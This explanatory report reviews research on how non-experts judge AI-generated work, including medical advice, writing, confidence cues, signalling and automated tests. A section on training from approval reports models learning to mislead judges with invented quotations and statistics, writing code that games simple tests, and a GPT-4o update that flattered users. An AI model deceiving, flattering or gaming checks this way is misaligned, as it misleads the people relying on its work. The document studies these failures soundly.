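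A few users did better. Some steered the conversation away from the chatbot's mistakes. One held back some symptoms and later used them to test the conditions the chatbot suggested. This is a good way to check a diagnosis without medical training, because a correct diagnosis should also fit the symptoms the chatbot hadn't been given. Two others seem to have relied on the chatbot's manner, such as how confident it sounded.

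Other errors would have been almost impossible for a single user to catch. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Each person saw only one reply, so neither could compare the two and see that something was wrong.

A lack of medical training does not explain all of this, because specialists can also fail to recognise when the AI is right. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only marginally better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

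### Does it help to work in a neighbouring field?

The oven manager can't read Korean at all, but many people use AI for work close to their own. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) compared 78 employees of IG, a British financial technology firm, whose jobs were at different distances from the same task. According to *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, an article about the experiment, 12 were web analysts, who regularly write articles for IG's website, and 26 were marketing specialists, who do related work but don't usually write such articles. That leaves 40 technologists, who were software developers and data scientists with no background in marketing or writing.

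Everyone outlined an article and then wrote it. The researchers chose at random who could use IG's own generative AI tools, and IG executives scored the results from 1 to 5. The average scores below come from Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026).

| Group | Outline without AI | Outline with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts (12) | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
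| Marketing specialists (26) | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technologists (40) | 3.02 | 4.05 | about 3.4 |

With AI, all three groups produced outlines of about the same quality, and the marketing specialists' articles were about as good as the web analysts'. But the technologists' articles scored about 3.4 with or without AI. Vendraminelli and colleagues call the point at which AI stops closing the gap between outsiders and insiders the "GenAI wall". The groups were small. If half of the web analysts had AI, their score of 3.96 is the average of six articles, so the gap of 0.04 between them and the marketing specialists could easily be due to chance.

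These scores measure the quality of what people produced, not their ability to evaluate it. A technologist might have recognised every weakness in a draft but lacked the skill to fix it. Conversely, someone who accepted a good AI outline without reading it would have scored well. Ma and colleagues came closer to testing the ability to evaluate when they had professionals critique a finished notebook without AI.

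Interviews after the experiment suggest that poor judgement was at least part of the technologists' trouble. Candelon and Bojinov (2026), in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*, report that technologists often made the AI's text worse by editing it. They treated the article like technical documentation, removing phrases that sounded like marketing, cutting the text below the best length for search engines, and deleting lines that invited readers to do something, such as open an account. One data scientist admitted not fully understanding what the AI was doing and adding "random stuff" to make the article sound more like marketing.

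Harvard Business Review gives a slightly different account, in which many technologists copied and pasted the AI's suggestions. Both accounts may be true of different people, but they have different implications. If the AI's unedited drafts would have scored 3.9, the technologists' edits made them worse. If the drafts would have scored 3.4, the technologists couldn't improve them, or couldn't tell the AI what to write. Scores for some unedited drafts would have shown which explanation was right.

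The marketing specialists are the best example here of people who seem to have judged well without being able to do the task as well as a specialist. Olga Pirog, who used to lead data and AI work at IG, told Harvard Business Review that the marketers already knew what good content looked like but lacked experience in writing it. This sounds much like the connoisseurship of Collins and Evans's theatre critics. It would encourage anyone who uses AI in a neighbouring field, but the evidence comes from interviews and scores for finished articles.

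### When readers disagree about what is good

An analysis that tests one price when the task was to test a range is wrong no matter who reads it. There is no such objective standard for prose, so a lay reader who disagrees with an expert about it may not be making a mistake.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared the judgements of 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing with those of 516 college graduates with no special training in literature. Both groups read pairs of passages of up to 450 words, each imitating a celebrated author such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang, and chose the better-written one. In each pair, one of the trained writers had written one passage and an AI model the other. Readers did not know which was which, and the trained writers never judged their own work.

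When the AI had only instructions and sample passages to go on, the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages, choosing the AI passage about 26% of the time (odds ratio 0.13), while the general readers chose it about 57% of the time (odds ratio 1.82). The odds ratio here is the odds that the AI passage wins divided by the odds that the human one does. For the trained readers, that is roughly 0.36 divided by 2.8.

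The general readers agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. They scored 0.08 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, while the trained readers scored 0.41. Knowing which of two passages one general reader preferred would help the manager very little in predicting another's choice.

There is some evidence that the general readers missed the clichés that put off the trained readers. Trained readers disliked passages that AI-detection software flagged as machine-written, and the density of clichés explained about 16% of that effect, while general readers did not mark such passages down. Whether this was an error depends on which quality is being judged. The general readers are a better guide than the trained ones for a publisher who wants a book that the public will enjoy, but a worse guide for a student who wants to get into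 a graduate writing programme.

The readers also judged which passage better captured the author's style, using a real passage by the author for comparison. That task is closer to checking a claim against its evidence. The general readers still had no significant preference, while the trained readers again strongly preferred the human passages. Seeing the author's own writing apparently did not help the general readers much if they didn't know what to look for in it.

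They did much better when the difference was larger. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Trained readers now thought the AI had captured the style better 74% of the time, and general readers 80%. They thought the AI's passages were better written 58% and 70% of the time, respectively. The trained readers' change of mind suggests that they had not been favouring other trained writers out of loyalty or shared taste.

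Lay judgements can also depend on what else people have just read. In the study of replies to therapy patients that Reiter describes, people rated the same replies from real therapists as less coherent when the other replies came from GPT-3 than when they came from the weaker GPT-2. The effect was considerably stronger among lay people than among therapists, and one lay rater marked the same reply as coherent in one experiment and incoherent in the other. Someone who is used to polished AI text may therefore mark down a human's work even if nothing is wrong with it.

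### Which errors do people miss?

There is no overall detection rate to report, because none of these studies planted a known number of errors in AI output and counted both how many of them people found and how many correct passages they wrongly flagged. The table compares what the studies did measure, arranged by what a reader would have to do to catch the problem.

| What the reader has to do | Example | Distance from the reader's field | Result |
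|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the answer with the question | The AI tests one price instead of a range | Familiar subject, unfamiliar method | 5 of 10 noticed; 8 of 9 when the answer was in steps (Virk and Liu) |
| Notice that something is missing | The AI ignores holidays when explaining peaks in sales | Familiar subject, unfamiliar method | Most people missed it (Virk and Liu) |
| Check a claim against its evidence | The AI suggests a condition that doesn't fit the symptoms | Unfamiliar subject, though users knew the symptoms | 38.7% of the conditions users listed were correct, against 34.0% of those suggested (Bean and colleagues) |
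| Apply the standards of a field | The AI writes clichéd literary prose | Familiar language, no literary training | General readers chose the AI about 57% of the time, trained readers about 26% (Chakrabarty and colleagues) |

People were best at finding errors when everything they needed was on the page and they could compare it just by reading. They did worse when they had to think of a relevant fact that wasn't there, even one they knew well, as marketers know about holidays.

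This helps to explain why the marketers at IG seem to have judged AI's work well while Virk and Liu's marketers did not. Both groups were dealing with marketing, but IG's marketers were reading articles, a kind of work they already understood, while Virk and Liu's were reading about statistical methods. How far a task is from someone's field may therefore depend on its method as well as its subject. The oven manager knows her market better than any data scientist, but that knowledge will not necessarily help her find the flaw in a statistical forecast of it.

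When laypeople know what a piece of writing is for, their judgements can be close to those of experts. Reiter recalls that when he and his colleagues had both groups evaluate weather forecasts in 2009, the results did not differ hugely. Most people have used many weather forecasts and found out the next day whether they were right, but few have had that much practice with diagnoses or sales models.

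### Would the results be different with newer models?

All the AI models named in these studies date from 2024 or earlier. Virk and Liu used Llama 3.1 70B. Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and collected their data between August and October 2024. Chakrabarty and colleagues used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Models have become far more capable since then, and a current one would be less likely to test a single price when asked about a range.

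That doesn't mean people would find a larger share of the errors that remain. The obvious errors will probably disappear first, and the therapy study suggests that lay people's ratings may move further from experts' as AI writing gets better. But Chakrabarty and colleagues found that lay and trained readers agreed more when the AI's imitations improved. The two results are compatible because both groups can agree that a very good passage beats an ordinary one and still disagree about which of two similar passages is flawed. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but say it is unclear whether the people who use them will do better too.

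People could also find a smaller share of the errors and still be able to rely more on the work they accept. Suppose that 40 of every 100 analyses from an older model have a serious flaw, and that the oven manager catches half of the flawed ones and never rejects a sound one. She accepts 80 analyses, of which 20 are flawed, or one in four. A newer model produces only ten flawed analyses in every 100, but they are subtler and she catches two, or 20%. She now accepts 98 analyses, of which eight are flawed, or about one in 12.

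But she might respond by using the AI for bigger decisions. If she let the older model choose only the colour of a brochure but lets the newer one set the price of her ovens, each flaw she misses will cost more. If the average missed flaw costs more than two and a half times as much as before, the eight she misses now will cost her more in total than the 20 she missed with the older model.

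## What do people go by when they cannot check the substance?

When the oven manager accepts an analysis whose method she can't follow, she may be going by how well it reads, its six-page length, its confident tone and its list of sources. People relied on such proxies for quality long before chatbots, usually with good reason.

Chowdhury and Khan (2026), in *Evaluation in the Age of AI*, trace that reliance in universities to an assumption of "proportional effort". A teacher marks an essay to find out what the student understands. The essay used to be decent evidence of this, because a student could hardly write a good one without doing the thinking. Similarly, if a feature of a professional document takes knowledge or work to produce, it gives the reader some evidence of the knowledge or work behind the rest.

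### Six signs of quality

Fluent writing used to suggest that the writer knew the subject. Someone who writes smooth legal Korean has normally spent years reading it, and probably knows what a warranty has to cover. A language model, however, writes smoothly about nearly everything, including subjects on which it is often wrong. Fluency could mislead people even before language models. In the early 1970s Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to lecture on game theory in medical education as "Dr Fox". They coached him to fill the talk with contradictions and made-up words and to deliver it with warmth and humour. Audiences of psychiatrists, social workers and educators mostly rated it favourably. The study had no sensible lecture for comparison, so it can't show how much the delivery added, but it does show that trained people can listen to nonsense without objecting.

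Length used to be a rough guide to effort, because a consultant who had spent one afternoon on a problem would struggle to write 40 pages about it. A chatbot can stretch one paragraph to that length in minutes. Readers also give credit for length that adds nothing. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people found longer peer reviews of scientific papers more persuasive and informative, even when the information in them was the same.

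Confident wording is some evidence that a claim is well founded, because people who stand to lose from being wrong usually hedge when they are unsure. But confidence can have other causes. Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield (1998) showed people footage of a gunman and asked them to pick him out from photographs that did not include him, so everyone who chose a photograph was wrong. The experimenter then told some of them that they had identified the suspect, and they later remembered having been much more certain than the others did. A jury could not have known where that certainty came from.

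The wording of an AI's answer can have a very large effect on whether people rely on it. In an experiment called Rel-A.I., Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed 50 people only the beginning of an AI's answer and let them choose between using the finished answer and looking it up themselves. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) reprints the results: people relied on strongly worded answers 83% to 90% of the time, depending on the subject, and on weakly worded ones 6% to 15% of the time. They had little except the wording to go by, so the effect would probably be smaller if they saw the whole answer.

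Citations used to mean that the writer had found a source and was willing to be caught if it didn't exist. They were weaker evidence that the writer had read it. Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury (2003) noticed that the same misprints recurred in references to well-known physics papers, which suggests that people were copying the references from each other. They estimated that only about a fifth of those who cited a paper had read it. Language models can invent a paper, with a plausible title and real authors. Citations are the easiest of the six signs for a non-specialist to check, because she can search for the title. Checking whether a real source supports the claim takes longer and may require training.

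A complete-looking report used to be a sign of thorough work. If it had sections on costs, risks and legal duties, somebody had probably thought about all three, because there was no quicker way to write them. A chatbot can produce the usual headings of a risk report whether or not it has identified the risks that matter to the firm, and readers have never been good at noticing gaps. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of the reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was to blame. Some people saw a version with several major causes removed. They should have assigned all of those failures to the category for other problems, but they assigned only a small part of them. Experienced mechanics made much the same mistake.

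As a last resort, people who can't judge a product go by the producer's reputation, which is only as reliable as the judgement of earlier customers. John Chang and colleagues (2006) compared older patients' overall ratings of their health care with its technical quality, such as whether they had received the recommended tests and treatments. The two were unrelated, though patients gave higher ratings to doctors who communicated well. A patient who chose a doctor by such ratings would probably get one who communicates well but whose treatment is no better than average.

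A chatbot's reputation is also a weak guide because the quality of its work is very uneven. The manager may trust its Korean because she has seen it write dozens of good English emails, which she could judge.

These signs can lose their value even if AI makes the average report better. Suppose that half of all reports are sound, and that 80% of the sound ones but only 20% of the unsound ones are well written. A reader who sees a well-written report can then be 80% sure that it is sound. If AI helps everyone, so that 99% of sound reports and 95% of unsound ones are well written, she should be only 51% sure, barely more than the 50% she would start from without seeing the writing. If she still trusts good writing as much as before, she will be badly overconfident.

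### How much do people overrate AI's answers?

Steyvers and colleagues measured this overconfidence. Each participant saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Some questions were multiple-choice, on subjects from school physics to professional exams, and others were trivia. The researchers also recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer. Users don't normally see this probability, but it tends to be higher when the model is right.

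In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations. The researchers tested how well participants could tell right answers from wrong ones by, in effect, picking one of each at random and checking how often the person had been more confident in the right one. Guessing would give a score of 50%. Participants scored about 59% to 60%, depending on the model, while the models' own probabilities scored 75% to 78%. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

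The participants were also too confident overall, at least on the multiple-choice questions. With GPT-3.5, their stated confidence was off by about 29 percentage points on average. This is probably partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 got only 55% right, so anyone who expected its usual reliability would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions does less to explain why participants had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

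A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Responses with no explanation had about nine words and gave only the answer and how sure the model was of it. People trusted answers with short explanations more than answers with none, and answers with long explanations most, whether the answers were right or wrong. But the long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They were more confident in the right answer than the wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

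Participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% were no better at judging the model's answers to questions about it. Participants also gained little by overruling the model. On the multiple-choice questions, they also gave their own answers, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

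Participants trusted an answer less when its wording expressed doubt. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, people's confidence followed the model's accuracy more closely. Going by confident wording can therefore be reasonable, but it fails when the AI words its wrong answers as confidently as its right ones.

People also have to judge work they have done with AI. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 Americans 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. Participants solved 13.0 problems on average but thought they had solved 16.5. People who had worked on the same problems without AI in an earlier study averaged 9.5, so the AI probably helped a good deal, though less than its users believed.

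Participants had expected to solve about 16.0 of the 20 problems before they started, and working through them seems to have taught them little about how they were doing. They also thought ChatGPT would have solved 17.7 on its own, but it averaged 13.65. Much of their mistake may therefore have been about ChatGPT rather than themselves. Aalto University's news item about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, supports this reading. It reports that most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question, and that many pasted in the problem and accepted the answer. Someone who works like that will score about what ChatGPT scores, and will misjudge their own score if they misjudge ChatGPT's.

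The news item describes two experiments with about 500 people in all, half of whom worked without AI. The researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-estimates, but the AI users still overestimated themselves. Those who knew more about how AI works were more confident and less accurate, so courses on AI may not solve the problem. In the researchers' model of the data, the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the weakest performers are the worst judges of themselves, vanished when people used AI.

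People who use AI are not always overconfident. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people in five groups, four of which had used AI, predicted their scores on a six-item final test. All five groups predicted slightly too low. The group without AI underestimated its score by 0.93 items and the group that had AI with no added feedback or rewards by 0.53, but the differences between groups could be due to chance. People who predict their own test score are perhaps thinking mainly about their own ability. The participants in Fernandes and colleagues' study also had to judge ChatGPT's ability, and they overestimated it.

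### When models train on approval

Steyvers and colleagues suggest one reason AI explanations are more convincing than they should be. Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers or choose between pairs of them. The developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. This makes the answers more accurate if the raters can check the substance, but if they partly go by length and confidence, it also makes the answers longer and more confident.

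Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in practice, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program to solve a problem. The researchers trained models with RLHF and had people judge answers to 250 questions per task, without telling them whether an answer came from a model before or after the training.

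Wen and colleagues hired judges with relevant experience. Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, did the reading task and had three minutes per question. Ten students with experience of the programming language judged the programs. They had ten minutes each and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

The reading model went through two versions of the training, one using people's judgements of answers to this kind of question and the other using general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. "Wrong answers accepted" in the table is the share of wrong answers that people judged right, on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

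| Task and source of ratings | Rise in approval | Judgements that were mistaken | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings from the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training the models made people approve of their work more often, but the work was hardly more correct. In the first row, people ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. They didn't put in less effort after the training. They used their full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after it, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

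The models became better at appearing correct with training. Before training, a model might argue for one answer at the start and the other at the end, which judges easily noticed. After training, its arguments were consistent and the evidence it made up was more believable. On a question about open-access journals, it supported the wrong answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and a judge cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

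After training, the model wrote programs that were harder to read, so judges had to rely more on tests, and many wrong programs passed every test the judges thought of. In one example, the model's program from before training passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and its program from after training passed 26.8%, but the earlier program looked worse because it often failed the first test a judge tried.

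Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness instead of approval. Those models got more answers right, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from training on approval, not from reinforcement learning in general.

The result has limits. The models were small, with about seven billion parameters each, and are now old. Judges with an hour per question would surely have caught more. There were too few human ratings to train the programming model, so the researchers instead rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests of each program, since their judges mostly wrote simple tests themselves. The results of these tests matched individual judges' ratings nearly as well as the judges' ratings matched each other, but using them may have rewarded the model for exploiting simple tests more directly than real ratings would have.

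User approval can also distort a widely used product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had given weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signals that had limited flattery. Flattery is a different fault from arguing well for a wrong answer, so the episode supports the general worry about approval more than the particular finding about wrong answers.

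The problem may also shrink for some kinds of work, because developers now do much of their training on mathematics and code with automatic checks, which is closer to the version of the experiment that misled people less. Wei's verifier's law is about such easily checked tasks. A Korean warranty has no automatic check, so a developer who wants better warranties may still depend on what raters like. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure may not help the manager much, since models can defend their wrong answers when people question them.

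### When a sign of effort becomes cheap

A sign can also lose its value when no one has trained anything to mislead. Michael Spence's theory of signalling (1973) explains how.

Suppose the oven manager wants to hire a freelance programmer to fix her firm's order form, but she can't judge programming. Applicants can send her a stock letter at no cost or write a proposal about her form. A capable programmer quickly sees what the job involves and can write the proposal in ten minutes, while a weak one needs an hour. If their time is worth $30 an hour, the proposal costs the capable programmer $5 and the weak one $30.

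Suppose that sending a tailored proposal raises an applicant's expected earnings by $12. The capable programmer will write one because it costs him only $5, and the weak one won't because it would cost him $30. The manager can therefore tell them apart without knowing anything about programming. This gives her a reason to prefer tailored proposals, and that preference makes them worth $12. The method depends on the difference in cost, because if a proposal cost everybody $5, everybody would send one and she would learn nothing.

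With a chatbot, a tailored proposal costs each applicant a few cents, so both send one. The manager then can't tell who is capable and has no reason to pay more for a tailored proposal. The capable programmer could still spend ten minutes writing her own, but the manager couldn't tell it from one written by a chatbot.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) reports this pattern on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and freelancers bid for them. Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to 2024. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and the website's records to see how long the applicant had spent on the proposal.

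Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher for tailoring raised the applicant's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because applicants who spent more time wrote better-tailored proposals and were also more likely to complete the job.

After language models came into wide use, employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply. A better-tailored proposal no longer predicted that the applicant would complete the job. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took less time tended to be better tailored. Employers also had more to read, because the average job drew 63 applications instead of 29.

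Galdin and Silbert then estimated how the loss of this signal affects hiring. They modelled the market as it was before ChatGPT and simulated it without proposals, using only bids and facts such as applicants' ratings. In the simulation, the most capable fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least capable fifth 14% more often. The direction of these changes is more convincing than the exact percentages, because the simulation assumes that proposals became completely useless and the model infers ability from what applicants did rather than from tests.

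In the model, everything else employers could see about a worker, including their reputation on the website, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. The simulated employers still came out very slightly ahead because they paid lower wages. Capable workers bore most of the loss because they could no longer show their ability.

Kusumegi and colleagues reported in *Science* in December 2025 that sophisticated prose used to accompany better scientific papers, but no longer does when researchers write with language models. A journal editor with hundreds of submissions could once use the writing as a first filter, but doing so may now send weak papers to reviewers because they read well.

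The manager's Korean buyer is in a similar position. A page of good legal Korean used to suggest that a foreign firm took the deal seriously enough to pay a translator. Such a page now costs nothing, and the buyer may not know that.

### Workslop and the Deloitte report

People in companies have begun to call such pages workslop. Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) popularised the word in *Harvard Business Review* for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. The recipient has to work out what it means, correct it or redo it. The sender saves time by leaving the recipient to make the draft fit for use, which Abdulhamid and colleagues' interviewees found to be the harder part.

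Their evidence is a survey in which American office workers reported how often they received workslop and how much time they lost to it. Some of the authors work for BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers and so has an interest in workplace problems. Nobody checked whether the work was really poor or whether AI had produced it. Some respondents may have blamed AI for ordinary bad work. Others may have been satisfied with a fluent, empty report, and the survey can't count those cases. The survey is reasonable evidence that the experience is common, but it is a poor measure of the time lost.

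In the best-known case, from 2025, Deloitte, one of the world's largest consulting firms, gave an Australian government department a report on a computer system that helps penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The report had nearly every sign of quality a reader could want. It was long and professionally written, had a full set of references, and came from a famous firm that charged a large fee.

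Some of the references in Deloitte's report were to works that did not exist. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who had no part in the project, noticed them after the department published it. One was a book attributed to a colleague, on a subject outside her field, and he saw at once that something was wrong because he knew her work. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that its staff had used a language model, and agreed to repay part of its fee. It maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected.

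That may be true, since a report can reach sound conclusions and still have false references. But a reader who had trusted the conclusions because of the references no longer had that reason to trust them. Rudge spotted the book from memory, but anyone in the department could have caught it by searching for the title in a library catalogue.

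## When can a score built into the workflow stand in for expert judgement?

Software can search a library catalogue for a title by itself. AI tools increasingly run checks like this and show the user the result as a number, which gives the oven manager better evidence than a confident tone. Her coding assistant may report that the firm's new order form passed 48 of 48 tests, and her translation software may score the Korean warranty 94 out of 100. Such a score can replace an expert's judgement only if the manager would mostly make the same decisions with it as with the expert's advice. She can't check whether she would, because she has no expert to compare the score with.

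### Who sets the standard?

| Score | What it reports | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Test pass rate | The share of automatic tests that a program passes | Whoever wrote the tests, sometimes the AI that wrote the program |
| Model confidence | The model's estimate of the chance that its answer is right | The model's developer, through training |
| Rubric score | How many items on a list of criteria the work meets | Whoever wrote the list |
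| LLM judge's verdict | A language model's rating of the work, or its choice between two versions | Whoever wrote the judge's instructions, and the people whose ratings shaped its training |

A test pass rate depends on what the person who wrote the tests expected the program to do. A test of an order form might enter three ovens at $900 each and check that the total is $2,700. If the firm gives 10% off orders of three or more and the test writer didn't know, a form that overcharges customers will pass and a correct one will fail.

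Model confidence can mean either the probability a model assigns to an answer or the confidence a chatbot states in its reply. Steyvers and colleagues used the first, which separated right answers from wrong ones much better than people did. A chatbot that writes "I am 95% sure" produces that figure in the same way as the rest of its text, and the figure may not match the probability. With either measure, the only way to find out how often answers given 95% confidence are correct is to collect many of them and count the correct ones. A developer may have done this for exam questions but probably not for Korean warranties.

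Rubrics often come with an **LLM judge**, a language model that scores the output of a model or a person. Tools such as Google's Stax and EvalAssist let users write criteria in plain language for a judge to apply. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared the criteria that specialists, lay people and five language models wrote for tasks in nutrition and maths teaching. Specialists asked for correct facts and for explanations that wouldn't leave a misconception. Lay people cared more about whether the answer was usable and well presented, and the models mostly wrote procedural checks on what the task had asked for.

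After reading an answer, specialists added criteria to address its errors and lay people added criteria to address its gaps, but the models did neither. If a manager has a chatbot write the rubric for judging her warranty, a high score may therefore mostly mean that the warranty has the parts she asked for.

### The same pass means less on harder work

Even a good check lets some bad work through, and the share of passing work that is bad depends on both the check and how much of the work was bad to begin with. Suppose a check passes every good item and catches 60% of the bad ones. If 20 of 100 items are bad, it stops 12 and passes 8 along with the 80 good ones, so 8 of the 88 passing items, or 9%, are bad. If 60 of 100 are bad, it stops 36 and passes 24 along with the 40 good ones, so 24 of the 64 passing items, or 38%, are bad. A pass is therefore much weaker evidence of quality on harder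 work, where more of the items are bad.

The manager would probably learn to trust a check on easy jobs, such as product descriptions, and then rely on it for contracts. The check may also catch a smaller share of the errors in contracts, because those errors are subtler. If it caught only 30% of the 60 bad items, 42 of the 82 that passed would be bad, which is just over half.

Many AI tools respond to a failed check by trying again until the work passes. This helps if the AI can use the failed check to find what was wrong. But if each new attempt is as likely to be bad as the first, retrying adds bad items to the accepted work. In the batch with 60 bad items, the AI redoes the 36 that failed until they pass, and about 38 of the final 100 are bad. Without retries, the manager would have accepted 24 bad items and known that 36 others needed attention.

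### When a good correlate misleads

Doctors have long used **surrogate endpoints**, which are measurements that stand in for an outcome that is slower or harder to observe. Blood pressure, for example, is a surrogate for strokes, because a drug can lower it within weeks but a trial may need years to show fewer strokes.

In the 1980s doctors knew that people with frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. Many prescribed encainide and flecainide, which suppressed those heartbeats, in the hope of saving lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo. This part of the trial admitted only people whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed, so all of them had, in effect, passed the check. Those who took encainide or flecainide were more than twice as likely to die as those who took the placebo.

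Thomas Fleming and David DeMets (1996) reviewed this case and others like it, and explained how a measurement can follow an outcome closely and still mislead. The measurement may be only a sign of the disease, so that improving it doesn't change the outcome. It may reflect one cause of the outcome but miss the others. Or the treatment may affect the outcome by a route that the measurement doesn't cover, as the heart drugs apparently did. Scores for AI-assisted work can go wrong in similar ways. Spelling mistakes in a human translation are a fair sign that the translator was careless with the meaning too, but software that corrects the spelling doesn't correct errors in meaning.

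In 1989, Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition than correlation. Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate measurement, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve her prediction of the outcome. In symbols, P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S), where Y is the outcome, S the surrogate and T the treatment. The heart drugs failed this condition because a patient whose heartbeat was steady on the drug was more likely to die than one whose heartbeat was equally steady without it. For software tests to meet the condition, programs that pass the same tests would have to be equally good whether a person or an AI wrote them.

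In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026), who works at Spotify, argues that a company needs a further kind of evidence before it can base its decisions on a score alone. In his example, an LLM judge scores a sample of a customer-support chatbot's replies, but the company wants to solve customers' problems, so that they don't ask for a human or come back within a week. It can measure this with an A/B test, which randomly assigns customers to the old or new version of the chatbot.

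Developers usually validate a judge by showing that its verdicts on individual replies match people's, or that it ranks models as people do. Neither shows whether a change that raises the judge's score will solve more problems. To learn that, the company has to look at many past changes and compare each one's effect on the score with its effect on customers. Schultzberg calls a reliable link between these two effects "trial-level surrogacy". He proves that neither this link nor Prentice's condition implies the other.

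The past changes also have to resemble the next one. If bug fixes raise both the score and customer satisfaction, while changes of tone affect neither, then a higher score goes with happier customers across all the changes. But among the bug fixes alone, those with the highest scores may not satisfy customers any more than the rest. Schultzberg constructs a case where two groups of changes each show no relationship between score and outcome, yet combining them gives a squared correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

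Schultzberg also tried his method on 183 headline experiments from the website Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how many people clicked on it. Both measurements were fairly precise, but after correction for noise the squared correlation between their changes was only 0.023, so a precise score can be nearly useless for a decision. The weak link is not very surprising because, as Schultzberg points out, clear headlines and tempting ones are different things.

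### Do programs that pass their tests work?

Automatic checks are more developed in software than almost anywhere else. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An AI agent proposes a change to a project's code, and automatic tests check whether the change solved the problem.

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers from three software projects to review 296 AI-written changes. Maintainers decide which changes go into a project. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, they would have turned down about half of the changes that had passed the SWE-bench tests. The Decoder also reports that many of the rejections were for functional errors, so in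 those cases the AI had not fixed the underlying problem.

Maintainers can be inconsistent about what they accept, so the researchers also had them review some human-written changes. The figure of about half allows for this inconsistency. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* puts the rejected share at between half and two thirds, depending on the model. The AI's changes did worse than the human ones although both had passed the tests, so the tests do not meet Prentice's condition.

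METR warns against treating this as a limit on what AI can do. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after comments from a maintainer, as a human developer would.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports a February audit of 27.6% of the benchmark's problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected working solutions. This establishes only that at least 16% of all the problems are flawed (59.4% of 27.6%), although The Decoder gives 59.4% as the share for the whole benchmark.

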